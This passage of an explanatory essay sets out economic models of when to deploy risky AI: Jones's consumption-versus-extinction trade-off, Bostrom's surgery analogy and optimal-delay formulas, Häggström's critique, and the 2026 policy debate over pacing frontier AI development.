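At first a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, so the left side is 1% × 6 = 6%. This is less than 10%, so people should switch the AI on. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should switch it off when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, because the left side then reaches 10%.

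When that happens depends on the utility function, which describes how much satisfaction people get from each level of consumption. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. The value of life then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich. By then the total chance of extinction is about one in three.

Economists often assume that satisfaction levels off faster than this. A number called γ (gamma) describes how fast it levels off, and is 1 for log utility. If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, and satisfaction can never rise above a certain ceiling. People should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

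The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, the left side starts at 12%, and people should never switch the AI on, even under log utility. At 1%, they should use it for 40 years. Jones says that both figures are "completely made up", and no expert could measure the difference between them.

In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which adopting it would still be worthwhile. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

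| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption, a singularity in the mathematical sense, makes people surprisingly little better off when γ is 2 or 3, because it only raises their well-being to its upper limit. Longer lives make much more difference. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so one can compare the two without converting either into money.

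The median answer in the latest large survey of AI researchers was a 10% chance of disaster. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, that risk would be too high to accept for economic growth alone, but acceptable if the AI also doubled life expectancy. People who disagree about how much risk to accept may therefore really disagree about how much AI would improve medicine.

Jones's percentages show what would maximise total satisfaction under his assumptions, but nobody has agreed to run these risks. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he notes that many people would find the first much worse. He also leaves out spending on safety. If such spending could lower the risk, he writes, it might be best to delay using the AI until the risk stopped falling.

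### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about the subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), however, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and stop ageing.

His simplest calculation counts only people who are alive now. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If nobody aged, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching a superintelligence that kills everyone with probability x therefore lengthens the average life if

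(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This result doesn't require a good estimate of the risk, since almost any estimate is below 97%. But it does depend on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In this model, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk of dying from something else during that year, which is about 2.5%. The length of the best delay depends on how fast the research works. Suppose the starting risk is 50%. With his formula:

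- if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero, because waiting achieves too little;
- if it removes 20% a year, the best delay is about seven years, by which time the risk is about 10%;
- if it removes 90% a year, the best delay is less than two years, because the work is soon done.

The middle case is like waiting for a test in the earlier example, and the slow-research case is like waiting and learning nothing. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, so nobody can calculate a date from the formula.

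Bostrom expects research to go fastest once people have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet fully deployed it, because they can then study the actual system. His advice for many of the cases he considers, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

Bostrom also models safety tests during this pause. The decision-makers start with no idea which of seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, is the true one. A riskier system is more likely to fail each test, and they keep working on it while it fails. They therefore cannot set a launch date in advance, only a rule for responding to the results. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

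In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. Bostrom had shown in 2003 that if people who do not yet exist also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. He openly acknowledges the omission, and writes in the paper's introductory note that he had planned to cover this view too but left it for future work. Häggström thinks it irresponsible to publish the half of the analysis that favours speed when the other half might never appear.

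Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom includes a version in which people value extra years less the more they already have, which lengthens the best delays but doesn't overturn his results. Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, just as a patient decides for herself whether to have an operation.

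### The dispute over slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They wrote that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, since the signatories wanted to be able to wait later if there turned out to be a reason to.

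They turned to governments because a company that slows down alone may achieve little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. In the worked example, a company that waits while its rival goes ahead loses 5 by waiting and is still exposed to the results of its rival's gamble, so it ends up at −15 on average.

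Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He considered it reckless to build AI too fast, but also thought that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

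Amodei's case for delay depends on using the time well. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed, because it depends on how people build and govern AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that bad choices could make the risk much worse but complains that Amodei merely asserts that good ones would make it very small. If Mowshowitz is right, a year or two might not reduce the risk enough.

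Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call. But Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to delay an intelligence explosion, because companies use their newest systems for research before releasing them.

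The United States and China would both have to cooperate on an AI slowdown, and both refused. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given some grounds for that charge, since he wants any slowdown paired with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

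Others oppose slowing down because they fear that a slowdown could itself do harm. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less scrupulous countries or continue in secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving while no new models were built, the eventual jump in ability could be larger and more dangerous than steady progress. A pause might also become permanent, because people could find a reason to postpone the launch each time the date came. A permanent ban would also remove the option of ever having the benefits.

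Chan and colleagues also worry about the drawbacks of delay and about governments exempting a favoured company. They still suggest that governments consider limits on how much AI abilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research in data centres. Because an explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking, they recommend preparing these measures in advance and using them only as evidence of the risks and benefits comes in.

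IFP, an innovation policy think tank, assessed the employees' letter and found "pacing" a vague word that could cover many policies. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating AI research, but thought the claims about serious risks, and about pacing as the right response, relied more on qualitative arguments. It still recommended that governments prepare by setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI, though progress could still be much faster than it is now.

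IFP thinks agreeing on thresholds might help the two sides compromise, because part of their disagreement is about how far automation will go. Someone who expects AI research to continue at its present pace would give up little by accepting a limit on a tenfold speedup.
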